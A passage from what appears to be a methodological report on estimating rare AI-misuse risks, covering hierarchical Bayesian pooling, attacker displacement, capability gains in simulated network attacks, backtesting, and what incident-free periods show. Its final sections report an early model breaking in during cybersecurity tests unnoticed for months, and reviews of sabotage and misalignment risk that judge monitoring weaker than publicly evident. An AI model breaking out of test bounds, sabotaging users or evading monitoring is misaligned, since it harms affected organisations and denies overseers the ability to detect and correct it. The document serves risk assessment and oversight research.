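The estimate for a group with many incidents therefore stays close to that group's own record, while the estimate for a group with few incidents moves towards the average. In practice the analyst doesn't know μ or κ either, and gives each its own prior. This second layer of priors makes the model hierarchical.

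Quigley, Bedford and Walls applied a similar method to British railways in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*. They studied 59 kinds of event involving passenger train derailments, which together had occurred 66 times in six years. More than half of the 59 had never occurred in that time, so dividing events by years would have given them a rate of zero. They estimated the common distribution from all 59 and then gave each kind's own record a weight of 72% or 76%, depending on how many miles trains had run.

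With the lower weight, a kind of event that had never occurred has an estimated rate of about 0.05 a year, or one every 19 years. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5 a year, ten times as high. For a kind that had occurred five times, the estimate drops from 0.83 a year to 0.65.

This works best with many groups. Quigley and colleagues warn that simple intervals are too narrow when the pool is small, because the intervals treat the common distribution as known. Even with 59 kinds of event, one of the distribution's two parameters was so uncertain that the weight on a kind's own record could be anywhere from about 38% to 84%. Three kinds of AI misuse are too few to show how widely such groups vary, so κ would depend mostly on the analyst's judgment. *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008), a guide for safety analysts, cautions that results can be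 very sensitive to how the model is set up when the variation is large.

### Exchangeability

Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one group's share to be higher than another's. The shares themselves can still differ. A simple test is to imagine the three shares written on unlabelled cards. If the analyst thinks the numbers would help them guess which card belongs to biological misuse, they don't regard the groups as exchangeable.

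Coal accidents show how merging data from different groups can mislead. Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg, in *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, compiled accidents that killed at least five people. OECD countries had 87 of them while producing 18,792 gigawatt-years of energy from coal, and China had 1,214 between 2000 and 2008 while producing 7,459. China's rate per gigawatt-year was about 35 times as high. Merging all the coal data would give a rate 13 times too high for the OECD and little more than a third of China's. Yet the average accident killed 13 people in China and 26 in the OECD, so a group with more frequent accidents can have less deadly ones.

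Spada and colleagues therefore analysed the groups separately. They also split the Chinese records into two periods because the completeness of the data had changed, so counts from the two periods weren't exchangeable. Counts of AI incidents from before and after a reporting law wouldn't be exchangeable either.

Nuclear analysts sorted plants into classes because, as Sattison explains, a model too specific to one plant has too little data behind it, while one that is too generic gives limited insight. The precursor programme used seven reactor classes in the mid-1980s and later redrew them as its models improved. For AI misuse, the classes might be data theft, ransomware and payment fraud against companies. The people behind these have similar motives, and an analyst would struggle to guess in advance which class has the highest share of severe cases.

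Records that share a label can have different causes. Some offshore blowouts, for instance, began with a ship collision or a hurricane, so they are poor evidence of how often a drilling crew loses control of a well.

### How fraud records can swamp biology

Suppose the records contain 1,000 severe frauds, none of them catastrophic, and no severe biological incidents at all. The analyst puts a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior on the average share μ and has to choose κ. For estimating the biological share, n clean fraud records then count as roughly

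κ × ln(1 + n/κ)

clean biological incidents.

| Assumed similarity | 1,000 frauds count as | Estimated chance that a severe biological incident becomes catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Identical groups | 1,000 incidents | 0.01% |
| κ = 1,000 | 693 incidents | 0.014% |
| κ = 10 | 46 incidents | 0.18% |
| κ = 1 | 7 incidents | 0.6% |
| Unrelated groups | 0 incidents | 1% |

The estimate varies a hundredfold across the rows, although no row includes an observed severe biological incident. The first row is the most likely to mislead because it looks the most precise. By the rule of three, 1,000 incidents with no severe cases put the severe share below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but that confidence comes entirely from fraud incidents.

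A looser prior between groups limits how much the fraud data can affect the biological estimate. With κ = 1, even a million clean frauds would count as only about 14 biological incidents. The analyst should choose κ before looking at the result and publish the estimate for several values of κ.

The other remedy is to model mass-casualty actors as a separate group, since they seem to be mostly different people from those behind less severe incidents, and to estimate their risk from past attempts. Binder's terrorism data include 28 biological attacks and attempts, none of which appears to have crossed SB 53's casualty threshold. Before using these data, the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe is 50% under one of the worked example's two priors and 1% under the other. After updating on the 28 attempts, the chances fall to 1.7% and 0.26%. At 0.8 attempts a year, these correspond to one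 catastrophe about every 70 years and one about every 480 years.

These 28 records shrink the gap between the priors from fiftyfold to less than sevenfold. The thousand frauds were informative only if the analyst already assumed that fraud resembles biological attack. Nearly all the attempts, however, predate capable AI.

### Precursor estimators and their tests

The two-layer approach has a long history in engineering. In 1983 the risk analyst Stan Kaplan published a "two-stage" Bayesian procedure that uses failure records from many plants to set the prior for one plant. In 1990 he applied Bayesian reasoning to precursors and near misses. Several researchers, including Bier in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data* (1993), worked on alternatives to the NRC's method of adding conditional probabilities.

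*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) showed that the NRC's sum overestimates the rate of severe core damage. Its Bayesian estimate uses successes as well as failures, so a backup pump that starts when needed also counts as evidence. The paper then used the estimated rate to calculate the probability of at least one core damage accident in a given period, as a measure of how close the industry had come to one.

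A chain of shares avoids the double counting in the earlier feedwater example. It uses the one pump failure in ten losses of feedwater only to estimate a share of 10%, so the expected number of accidents comes out at the correct 0.01, not 0.019. (A prior on the pump share would move this figure somewhat.)

It is harder to establish how much the choice of estimator matters in practice. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with three alternatives, including Bier's, on reactor data from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true frequency of core damage, so the paper can compare the estimators only with one another.

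Simulation gets around this, because the researcher sets the true rate and can see which estimator comes closest. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) tested several estimators this way. The worked example can be tested by hand. Suppose 1% of severe incidents become catastrophes, and the analyst sees one severe incident. Under Beta(0.5, 0.5), the estimate is 25% if the incident stops short of catastrophe and 75% if it doesn't, for an average of 25.5%, about 25 times too high. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the average is the correct 1.0%. But if the true share is 30%, the first prior gives an average of 40% and the second 3.6%, about eight times too low. With so little data, an estimator does well only when the true share is near its prior.

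The chain also treats the uncertainties in its shares as independent. If the analyst misjudges how skilled attackers are, several shares could be wrong in the same direction, and the interval for the final rate would be too narrow. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* studies this problem.

### Hierarchical models of industrial accidents

Offshore drilling has been a popular test case because it has few blowouts but many precursors. Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan (2014), in *Probabilistic risk assessment of major accidents*, combined an event tree with a hierarchical model, using records of kicks (unplanned flows of fluid into a well), leaks and failed blowout preventers from many rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. An analyst can take a prior from the pooled records and update it with data from one rig. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri linked accidents and near accidents through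 a multinomial model, in which each incident ends in exactly one outcome. The chain of shares has the same structure, since an incident that stops at "serious" also lowers the estimated share of serious incidents that go further.

Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) applied a similar model to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*. Their estimate responds more to changes in precursor data than a conventional Bayesian estimate does, which they consider an advantage. This helps only if the precursors themselves have become more or less frequent, because a more responsive model would also react more strongly if an AI company doubled its flags by loosening its classifier. Applying the model to one accident that had already happened can't show whether the estimated frequency was right.

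Spada and colleagues' study of energy accidents covers coal, oil and gas from 1970 to 2008, split into eight groups, with severity measured by the number of deaths. For each group, they compared six formulas for the severity distribution and weighted each by how well it fitted. The log-normal and the inverse Gaussian, another skewed distribution, together received nearly all the weight in every group. The generalized Pareto, the standard formula for extreme losses, had a weight of zero to two decimal places.

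This result is weaker evidence about catastrophes than it looks, because the weights reflect the fit to all accidents with five or more deaths, most of which are small. A formula can receive nearly all the weight by accurately describing accidents with 5 to 50 deaths and still be wrong about those with 5,000. Averaging over formulas protects an analyst from choosing one that fits most of the data poorly, but it doesn't establish the shape of the tail.

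### Borrowing a lookalike distribution

When a group has too little data for even a rough prior, an analyst can take one from outside AI. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes using "lookalike" distributions from comparable processes until enough AI data accumulate.

One version keeps the known distribution for most cases and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

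F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_known(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Here each F is the probability of an outcome no greater than t. In the other version, the analyst starts with the distribution for the process without AI, refits it as AI data arrive, and tests the fit statistically. If the fit is poor, the analyst switches to a heavier-tailed distribution.

Perrier demonstrates the idea on an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages lowered the average outcome, a measure of cost or time, from 13.0 to 11.8, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second simulation with a different structure, AI raised the overall average from 40 to 44 and the average of the worst 5% from 130 to 211.

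These results illustrate the method but are not evidence about AI, because Perrier chose the inputs, including a 2% chance of extreme failure. The inputs also make the AI forecaster's "extreme" errors typically smaller than its ordinary ones. The extreme errors average about 3.7, whereas the ordinary errors are typically about 8 in size. Checking simple figures like these before borrowing a distribution would catch this kind of problem.

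Borrowing loss data from another source is easiest to justify when the same mechanism produces both sets of losses. Ransomware losses from before 2023 are a reasonable proxy for losses from AI-assisted ransomware, because similar gangs extort similar victims, and what those victims can pay limits the size of a ransom. Hurricane losses would be a poor proxy even if they had the same tail index. Both datasets also need to measure losses in the same unit, count events by the same rule and have a similar chance of detecting each event. It is often safer to borrow only the shape of the severity distribution and estimate the number of events from AI records.

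Tests of fit provide little protection when there are few AI-assisted losses. With ten losses, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects the lookalike only if the observed and borrowed cumulative curves differ by at least about 41 percentage points at some loss size. The extreme part is even harder to check, because ruling out a 2% chance of extreme failure with 95% confidence takes about 150 cases without one, and ruling out a 0.1% chance takes about 3,000. Until enough cases accumulate, an analyst can discount the borrowed records as in the fraud example, so that 1,000 of them count as perhaps 46.

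### What a prior-driven estimate is good for

Even when the prior largely determines the answer, the model keeps the estimates consistent. Each level's frequency is a fraction of the frequency of the level below, so the model can't estimate that catastrophes are more frequent than severe incidents. The total is the sum of the groups, so no group can exceed it. The curves fitted separately to all terrorist attacks and to international ones broke this rule.

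Critics can also use the model to find which assumption they disagree with. Someone who finds 0.37 catastrophes a year absurd can trace it to the 25% in the last row of the first table. Replacing that with 5%, if they think it more realistic, lowers the estimate to 0.075 a year, or one every 13 years. If two analysts agree on every other number, they disagree only about what happens after an incident becomes severe.

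Finally, the model can rank new data by how much they would help. If a share's posterior carries the weight of N incidents, counting the prior, then observing m more is expected to reduce its variance by a fraction

m / (N + m)

Under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, N is 10,001 for the first share, 101 for the second and 2 for the third. Learning the outcomes of ten more incidents would therefore reduce the expected variance by 0.1% at the first level, 9% at the second and 83% at the third. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the reduction at the third level falls to 48%, but the order of the three levels stays the same.

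*Risk assessment of rare events* (Yang, Khan and colleagues, 2015) applies a related idea to offshore blowouts. It uses information theory to find the precursor that is most informative about how severe an accident would be.

The ranking implies that, for AI misuse, searching insurers' files and unpublished investigations for severe incidents is more useful than classifying another 10,000 phishing complaints. Finding ten past cases, with enough detail to show how each one ended, would improve the estimate more than years of additional minor reports. The search would have to include severe cases whatever their outcome, because favouring famous disasters would inflate the estimated share of severe incidents that become catastrophes.

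## Adjusting for attackers who adapt and models that change

Misuse records go out of date faster than data on reactor equipment because attackers adapt to defences and AI companies keep releasing more capable models. An estimate based on accurate records from January can therefore be wrong by June.

### Why a company's count can fall

Suppose an AI company bans 100 malicious users in one half-year, introduces a new safeguard, and bans 60 in the next. The table shows three possible explanations, with invented numbers.

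| | Malicious users on its platform | Share it detects | Bans | Malicious users elsewhere | Total malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 200 | 50% | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Less misuse | 120 | 50% | 60 | 300 | 420 |
| Better hiding | 200 | 30% | 60 | 300 | 500 |
| Displacement | 120 | 50% | 60 | 380 | 500 |

The company knows only the number of bans, which is the same in all three cases, although total misuse has fallen in just one of them.

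Anthropic's September 2026 report contains examples of both displacement and hiding. The virologists' platform that returned within days of a ban displaced some of its activity by using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude's refusals could then fall even if the researchers kept asking the same questions. The Russian espionage operation hid its malware by automatically rebuilding it after it was detected, so detections could drop after each rebuild without any drop in attacks.

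Even banning many accounts may not stop much activity. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

Displacement can still reduce harm if the alternative is less useful to the attacker. The bird flu researcher in the same report used only Anthropic's weakest models because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked that kind of work, and Anthropic judged that this substantially limited the uplift. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 3% chance of success with the best model and a 1% chance with a weaker one. If all 100 still try but use the weaker model, the expected number of successes falls from three to one.

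### Metal detectors and terrorism

The best-known test of displacement in terrorism concerns the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. Hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler 2013, first published in 1993) tested whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. It used quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a model in which the number of attacks of each type could depend on recent numbers of every type. It found that the metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased.

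The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the switch as one-for-one, with no change in the total number of incidents. A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security and found about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention research. The combined effect was not statistically significant, which is consistent with full displacement but doesn't prove it. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they were not independent tests.

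Displacement is usually weaker for ordinary crime. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder, such as better locks and street lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their comparisons. In 27%, crime also fell outside the places or offences the measure targeted. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the original reduction in crime.

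Someone who wants to misuse AI can open an account with another company in minutes, whereas a burglar may have to learn a new neighbourhood. This suggests that displacement is more common in AI misuse than in burglary, particularly among committed attackers, but there is no comparable set of studies for AI. An analyst could run the estimate with displacement rates of 25%, 50% and 100%. If a safeguard stops 40 attackers from using one model, the number who give up at those rates is 30, 20 and zero, respectively.

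### The dispute over bioterrorism risk

Event trees, which nuclear engineers use to score precursors, are harder to apply to attackers who adapt to defences. The US Department of Homeland Security used the method in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, with experts estimating the probabilities of attackers' choices. The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified mathematical and statistical mistakes, models with far more detail than the data could support, and basic problems in how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. The council wanted models that treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

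In an invented example, attackers can use route A, which works 50% of the time, or route B, which works 30% of the time. Experts estimate that 80% of attackers will choose A, so the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 46%. The government then strengthens the defences on route A, which cuts that route's success rate to 5%.

| Assumption about attackers | Chance that an attack succeeds |
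|---|---|
| Before the new defences | 46% |
| 80% still choose route A | 10% |
| All switch to route B | 30% |

An analyst who assumes the attackers will keep making the same choices concludes that the new defences prevent more than three-quarters of successful attacks. If the attackers notice the defences and switch, the reduction is about a third.

DHS (2008) defended its approach in a response that included Ezell and von Winterfeldt's poll of risk and decision analysts, and a review of probabilistic methods that other researchers had applied to intelligent adversaries. Supporters of these methods argue that a probability can express uncertainty about a person's choice just as it can about whether a pump will fail. On this view, an event tree can handle adaptation if analysts revise the attackers' probabilities after every change in the defences. In the example, they would reach the correct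 30% by moving all the attackers to route B.

In 2011 the risk analysts Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox further objected in the journal *Risk Analysis* that the probability of an attack depends on what the attackers know, which may differ from what the defenders know. When it does, even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give misleading estimates.

Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of having a serious weakness, and an attack succeeds if and only if its target has one. An attacker who picks a company at random succeeds 10% of the time, but one who can check all ten first succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The experts' estimate of 10% is correct for each company, but using it for the company this attacker chooses would greatly understate the risk.

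The same problem affects the precursor scores. In the accounting software example, the 20% chance of malicious code getting past the engineers came from a test with planted flaws. An attacker who learns which kinds of flaws the engineers miss could have a much higher chance of success.

Event trees can include reconnaissance, but the analyst then needs to know how many targets the attacker can check and how accurately. Analysts also need information about attackers to model intelligent adversaries. In a defender-attacker-defender model, the defender chooses protections, the attacker picks the best remaining attack, and the defender responds. The model can overstate the risk if real attackers are poorly informed or choose badly. The National Academies, the council's parent organisation, discussed exercises in which teams play the attackers, partly because group dynamics and unusual thinking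 can affect which attacks people attempt.

The two sides disagree less about the technical steps of an attack. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* describes a team that favours the defender-attacker-defender model but still sees "an important role" for probabilistic analysis of attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and attacks' consequences. For AI misuse, analysts could therefore keep the event trees for technical barriers but would have to re-estimate attackers' choices whenever a major safeguard or model changed.

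### When a new model changes the odds

New AI models can change the chance of a successful attack even if attackers and defences stay the same. Anterola and colleagues compiled results from successive models on the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

| Model | Release | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
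| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

The two February models failed in all 20 attempts, which puts their combined success rate below 14% with 95% confidence. That bound was reasonable for those models but did not apply to the models released two months later. Pooling all 65 attempts in the table gives a success rate of 12%, a fifth of Mythos Preview's rate.

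Partial results gave some warning. Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, although neither finished an attack. An analyst who recorded only complete attacks would have missed this progress.

Small samples make the later results uncertain. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval for its success rate of about 3% to 56%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 successes instead of 2. Success rates also depend on the version of the model and the computing budget. An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

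AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

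By December 2026, models could also defeat a better-protected network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. These results can't simply be added to the table, because the network is different.

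Neither test measures how often real attacks succeed. In the older one, the model starts with access to a small, undefended network. In the newer one, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Attackers may also have to wait for access to a model, since Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public.

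Even so, analysts can use such tests to rescore old precursors. Suppose a 2025 intrusion was scored at 1 in 1,000, partly because the attackers had only a 5% chance of getting through the rest of the network. If evidence from defended networks showed that attackers with a newer model had a 30% chance, the same intrusion would now score 6 in 1,000. The new score would be more useful for forecasting, though the old one would still be right for 2025.

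### Letting the rate change over time

The Poisson model behind the frequency-severity curve normally assumes a constant rate. A time-varying version lets the rate grow or shrink:

λ(t) = E(t) × e^(a + bt)

Here E(t) is the exposure at time t, a sets the starting rate per unit of exposure, and b is the growth rate. Nobody has measured the exposure behind the yearly counts in the hacking incident database discussed earlier, so an analyst might treat it as constant. Under that assumption, the best fit has incidents growing about 2.9-fold a year, which implies roughly 600 in 2027.

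If incidents continued at the 2026 rate, there would be about 200, compared with the forecast of 600. The forecast may be too high because growth has slowed, from 5.4-fold in 2024 to 3-fold in 2025 and about 2.5-fold in 2026. The forecasting model also can't separate growth in attacks from better reporting, or predict the effect of an unreleased AI model.

A change-point test checks for a sudden jump or drop. In the opening example, bans fell from 100 to 60. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 160 bans would have been equally likely to occur in either half-year, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1 time in 500. The analyst can be fairly confident that something changed, but can't tell from this test whether it was misuse, hiding or displacement.

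The evidence is weaker if the analyst tries every possible date and reports the biggest change, because one of many comparisons can look unusual by chance. The test is also of little use for severe incidents because they are so rare. If there were only two, and the periods before and after the safeguard were equally long, there would be a 25% chance that both happened before it even if the safeguard did nothing.

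### Giving old records less weight

Another approach is to keep all the records but count recent ones more heavily. With a six-month half-life, the weight of a record halves every six months:

w = 0.5^(age in months / 6)

An incident from today has a weight of 1, one from a year ago has a weight of 0.25, and one from four years ago has a weight of 0.004. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

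effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose a database has recorded 10 incidents a month for four years, or 480 in total. The weights add up to about 86 and their squares to about 43, so the effective sample is 86² / 43, or 172 incidents. Weighting therefore raises the standard error of the estimated rate from 4.6% to 7.6%, a modest loss of precision in exchange for more current data.

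Down-weighting old data loses much more precision when events are rare. If severe incidents happen once a year, four years of records contain about four of them, and the weights reduce the effective sample to 1.4. The same weights reduce four years without a catastrophe to the equivalent of 8.6 months, which raises the rule-of-three upper bound from 0.75 catastrophes a year to 4.2. With less weight on the old evidence, a high rate is harder to rule out, but the higher bound isn't evidence that the rate is high.

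Weighting also doesn't remove the effect of growth. If incidents grow 2.9-fold a year, the weighted average is only about 57% of the current rate. A shorter half-life would bring the average closer to the current rate but leave even fewer records, so a model with an explicit trend is better when growth is steady. The best half-life may differ between steps of an attack. Evidence about what a model can do may be obsolete within months, while evidence about how quickly a water utility can warn its customers could stay valid for years.

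### Sharing counts between companies

Companies can look for displacement by comparing their records. Suppose one company's bans fall from 100 to 60 after it adds a safeguard, while a second company's rise from 50 to 80. If both still detect the same share of misuse, up to 30 of the 40 missing users may have moved to the second company. But if the second company improved its classifier that month, the whole increase might come from better detection. Matching identifiers across the two ban lists would be better evidence than the totals, and would keep the companies from counting one person twice.

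AI companies already share some leads. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after being removed, and Anthropic then found an influence operation in Kenya. Sharing regular counts would be more useful for estimating rates, if the companies used the same definitions and disclosed changes to their detection systems.

Shared counts would still omit attackers who run a model on their own computers. For example, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not shut it down.

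## Testing the estimate and using it in decisions

No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts cannot check a forecast of one against real cases. They can still test the forecasting method by using it to predict smaller events that are already on record.

The tests in this section use one invented estimate. A database lists 1,000 AI-assisted thefts and extortions from companies over four years, each costing at least $100,000. Of these, 100 cost at least $1 million and 8 at least $10 million, and the largest cost $60 million. The analyst uses a tail index of 1, so each tenfold rise in the loss threshold cuts the frequency tenfold. With 500 incidents expected next year, the forecast for losses above $1 billion is 500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05 a year (one every 20 years).

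### Predicting larger events from smaller ones

The analyst first sets aside the sizes of the 100 largest losses, keeping only the fact that each exceeded $1 million. One loss in ten exceeded $1 million, so about 10 of the 100 should have exceeded $10 million, with a 95% range of 4 to 16. Eight did, so the method passes this test.

This test is lenient. If the tail index above $1 million were really 1.3, about 5 losses would exceed $10 million, and the method would still pass the test about three times in four. But its forecast of the number of losses above $1 billion would be eight times too high.

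### Predicting later years from earlier ones

The yearly counts in the database are 100, 180, 320 and 400. A constant growth rate fitted to the first three years predicts about 570 incidents in the fourth, with a 95% interval of roughly 460 to 700. The actual count of 400 is below that interval, so the method fails. The analyst should stop assuming constant growth and widen the next forecast. The forecast of 500 incidents for next year assumes that growth stays at its latest rate of 25%.

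Late reports can hide a failure like this. If 70 of the third year's incidents had not yet reached the database, the same method would have predicted about 400 and seemed right. The analyst should therefore allow every year the same time for reports to come in.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts where they discussed backtesting, which means comparing a model's predictions with past values. The participants thought incident data useful both for this and for building the model. But they worried about selection effects, and about developers publicising their successes and not their failures. Many incident records also omit which AI tools or capabilities the attacker used, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm to attribute to AI.

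Damage figures also vary widely between sources, which makes backtesting difficult even when the records exist. Suppose the small losses in the invented database come from police complaints, and the large ones come from news reports that put damage twice as high as the complaints would. With a tail index of 1, doubling the large losses doubles the number of losses above $10 million, so the analyst might reject a good method or accept a bad one.

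### Comparing the estimate with a scenario model

A scenario model estimates the same risk from the steps of an attack. Suppose criminals make 40 attempts a year to plant malicious code in widely used business software, 5% of the attempts reach customers, and 1 in 100 of those costs more than $1 billion. The result is 0.02 a year, compared with 0.05 from the loss records. The scenario's figure should be lower because it covers only one kind of attack. A result of 0.5 would have contradicted the loss records, because one kind of attack can't be more frequent than all kinds together.

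Agreement between the two estimates is informative only if they are independent. If the analyst got the "1 in 100" by extending the tail of the same database, both estimates depend on the same doubtful assumption.

Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models with different structures. When the models disagree, the analyst learns which structural choices matter most. The workshop participants also suggested that many current methods give lower bounds, because these methods cover only a small part of the possible scenarios.

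### Changing one assumption at a time

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the estimate with each assumption changed in turn. The original estimate is 0.05 a year.

| Changed assumption | New estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| Incidents stay at 400, or grow 1.8-fold to 720 | 0.04 or 0.07 |
| The tail index is 1.1, or 0.9 | 0.02 or 0.13 |
| The tail index is 2 for losses above $100 million | 0.005 |
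| Half of all losses never reach the database | 0.10 |
| AI made no material difference in half of the incidents | 0.025 |
| A second group causes one such loss a decade | 0.15 |

Research on whether the tail steepens above $100 million, or whether a second group exists, is worth more than better data on next year's growth, because the research could change the answer severalfold and the growth data would hardly change it.

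Changing one assumption at a time understates the uncertainty, because several could be wrong in the same direction. Applying all the changes that lower the estimate together gives 0.001 a year, and applying all those that raise it gives 0.46. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models assume independent inputs, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the links between inputs takes a lot of work, since 5 inputs have 10 possible pairs and 10 inputs have 45.

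The workshop participants also saw promise in Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs responsible for it. If the inputs keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least internally coherent, though it could still be wrong about the world.

### Why passing says little about the tail

The backtests support the method for losses up to about $10 million. The invented estimate implies an average of 0.1 billion-dollar losses in four years, so the chance of recording none was 90%. That chance would be 100% if criminals could never take more than $200 million, and still 37% if billion-dollar losses were ten times as frequent as the estimate implies. Four years of records can't reliably distinguish these three cases.

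Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. They suggest testing parts of the model instead. If a scenario model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into a network from 2% to 5%, researchers can run a randomised trial and compare the result with that assumption. They should make the comparison before adding the trial data to the model, because data already used in the model can't serve as an independent check.

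### When nothing serious has happened

AI companies already use their experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this experience as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the organisations using it. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes it in the background evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. In the August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic infers from earlier models that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives three other arguments for this conclusion, including its tests of the models' behaviour.

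Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its ratings therefore don't apply directly to catastrophes as defined by SB 53, and a "low" rating doesn't mean that a $1 billion incident is unlikely.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has also relied on the absence of incidents. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. A June progress report by METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources of information about AI agents.

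A period without incidents is stronger evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would cause visible incidents often. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause a major incident about once a month. Six weeks without one would lower that 10% to 2.7%. If a dangerous model would cause a major incident only once a decade, the same six weeks would lower it to 9.9%. A few weeks of use can therefore provide evidence against frequent accidents, but almost none against a rare catastrophe.

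Detection matters too. If monitoring would catch only a fifth of the monthly incidents, six quiet weeks lower the 10% only to 7.8%.

An incident can go unnoticed for months. Of the four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier, the last one found happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its first risk assessment of that model in February but didn't find the incident until August. The company says its first search, run quickly with AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that staff later came across while gathering material for METR.

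According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap, and its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons worsened as a result. By the rule of three, a year without a detected event gives an upper bound of 3 events a year. If the detector did not work at all for eleven of those months, the bound rises to 36 a year, because only one month was monitored.

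An older model's clean record may also be weak evidence about a newer model. Anthropic's August assessment lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale." Capabilities have already jumped this way. For example, Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack that Opus 4.6 had always failed.

### METR's reviews of the August assessment

The commentary also reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the assessment far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment,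 and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether or not it is misaligned, so the absence of catastrophes gives almost no evidence about its alignment. A more capable model could be dangerous even if no earlier model caused a catastrophe.

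The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but redacted nothing.

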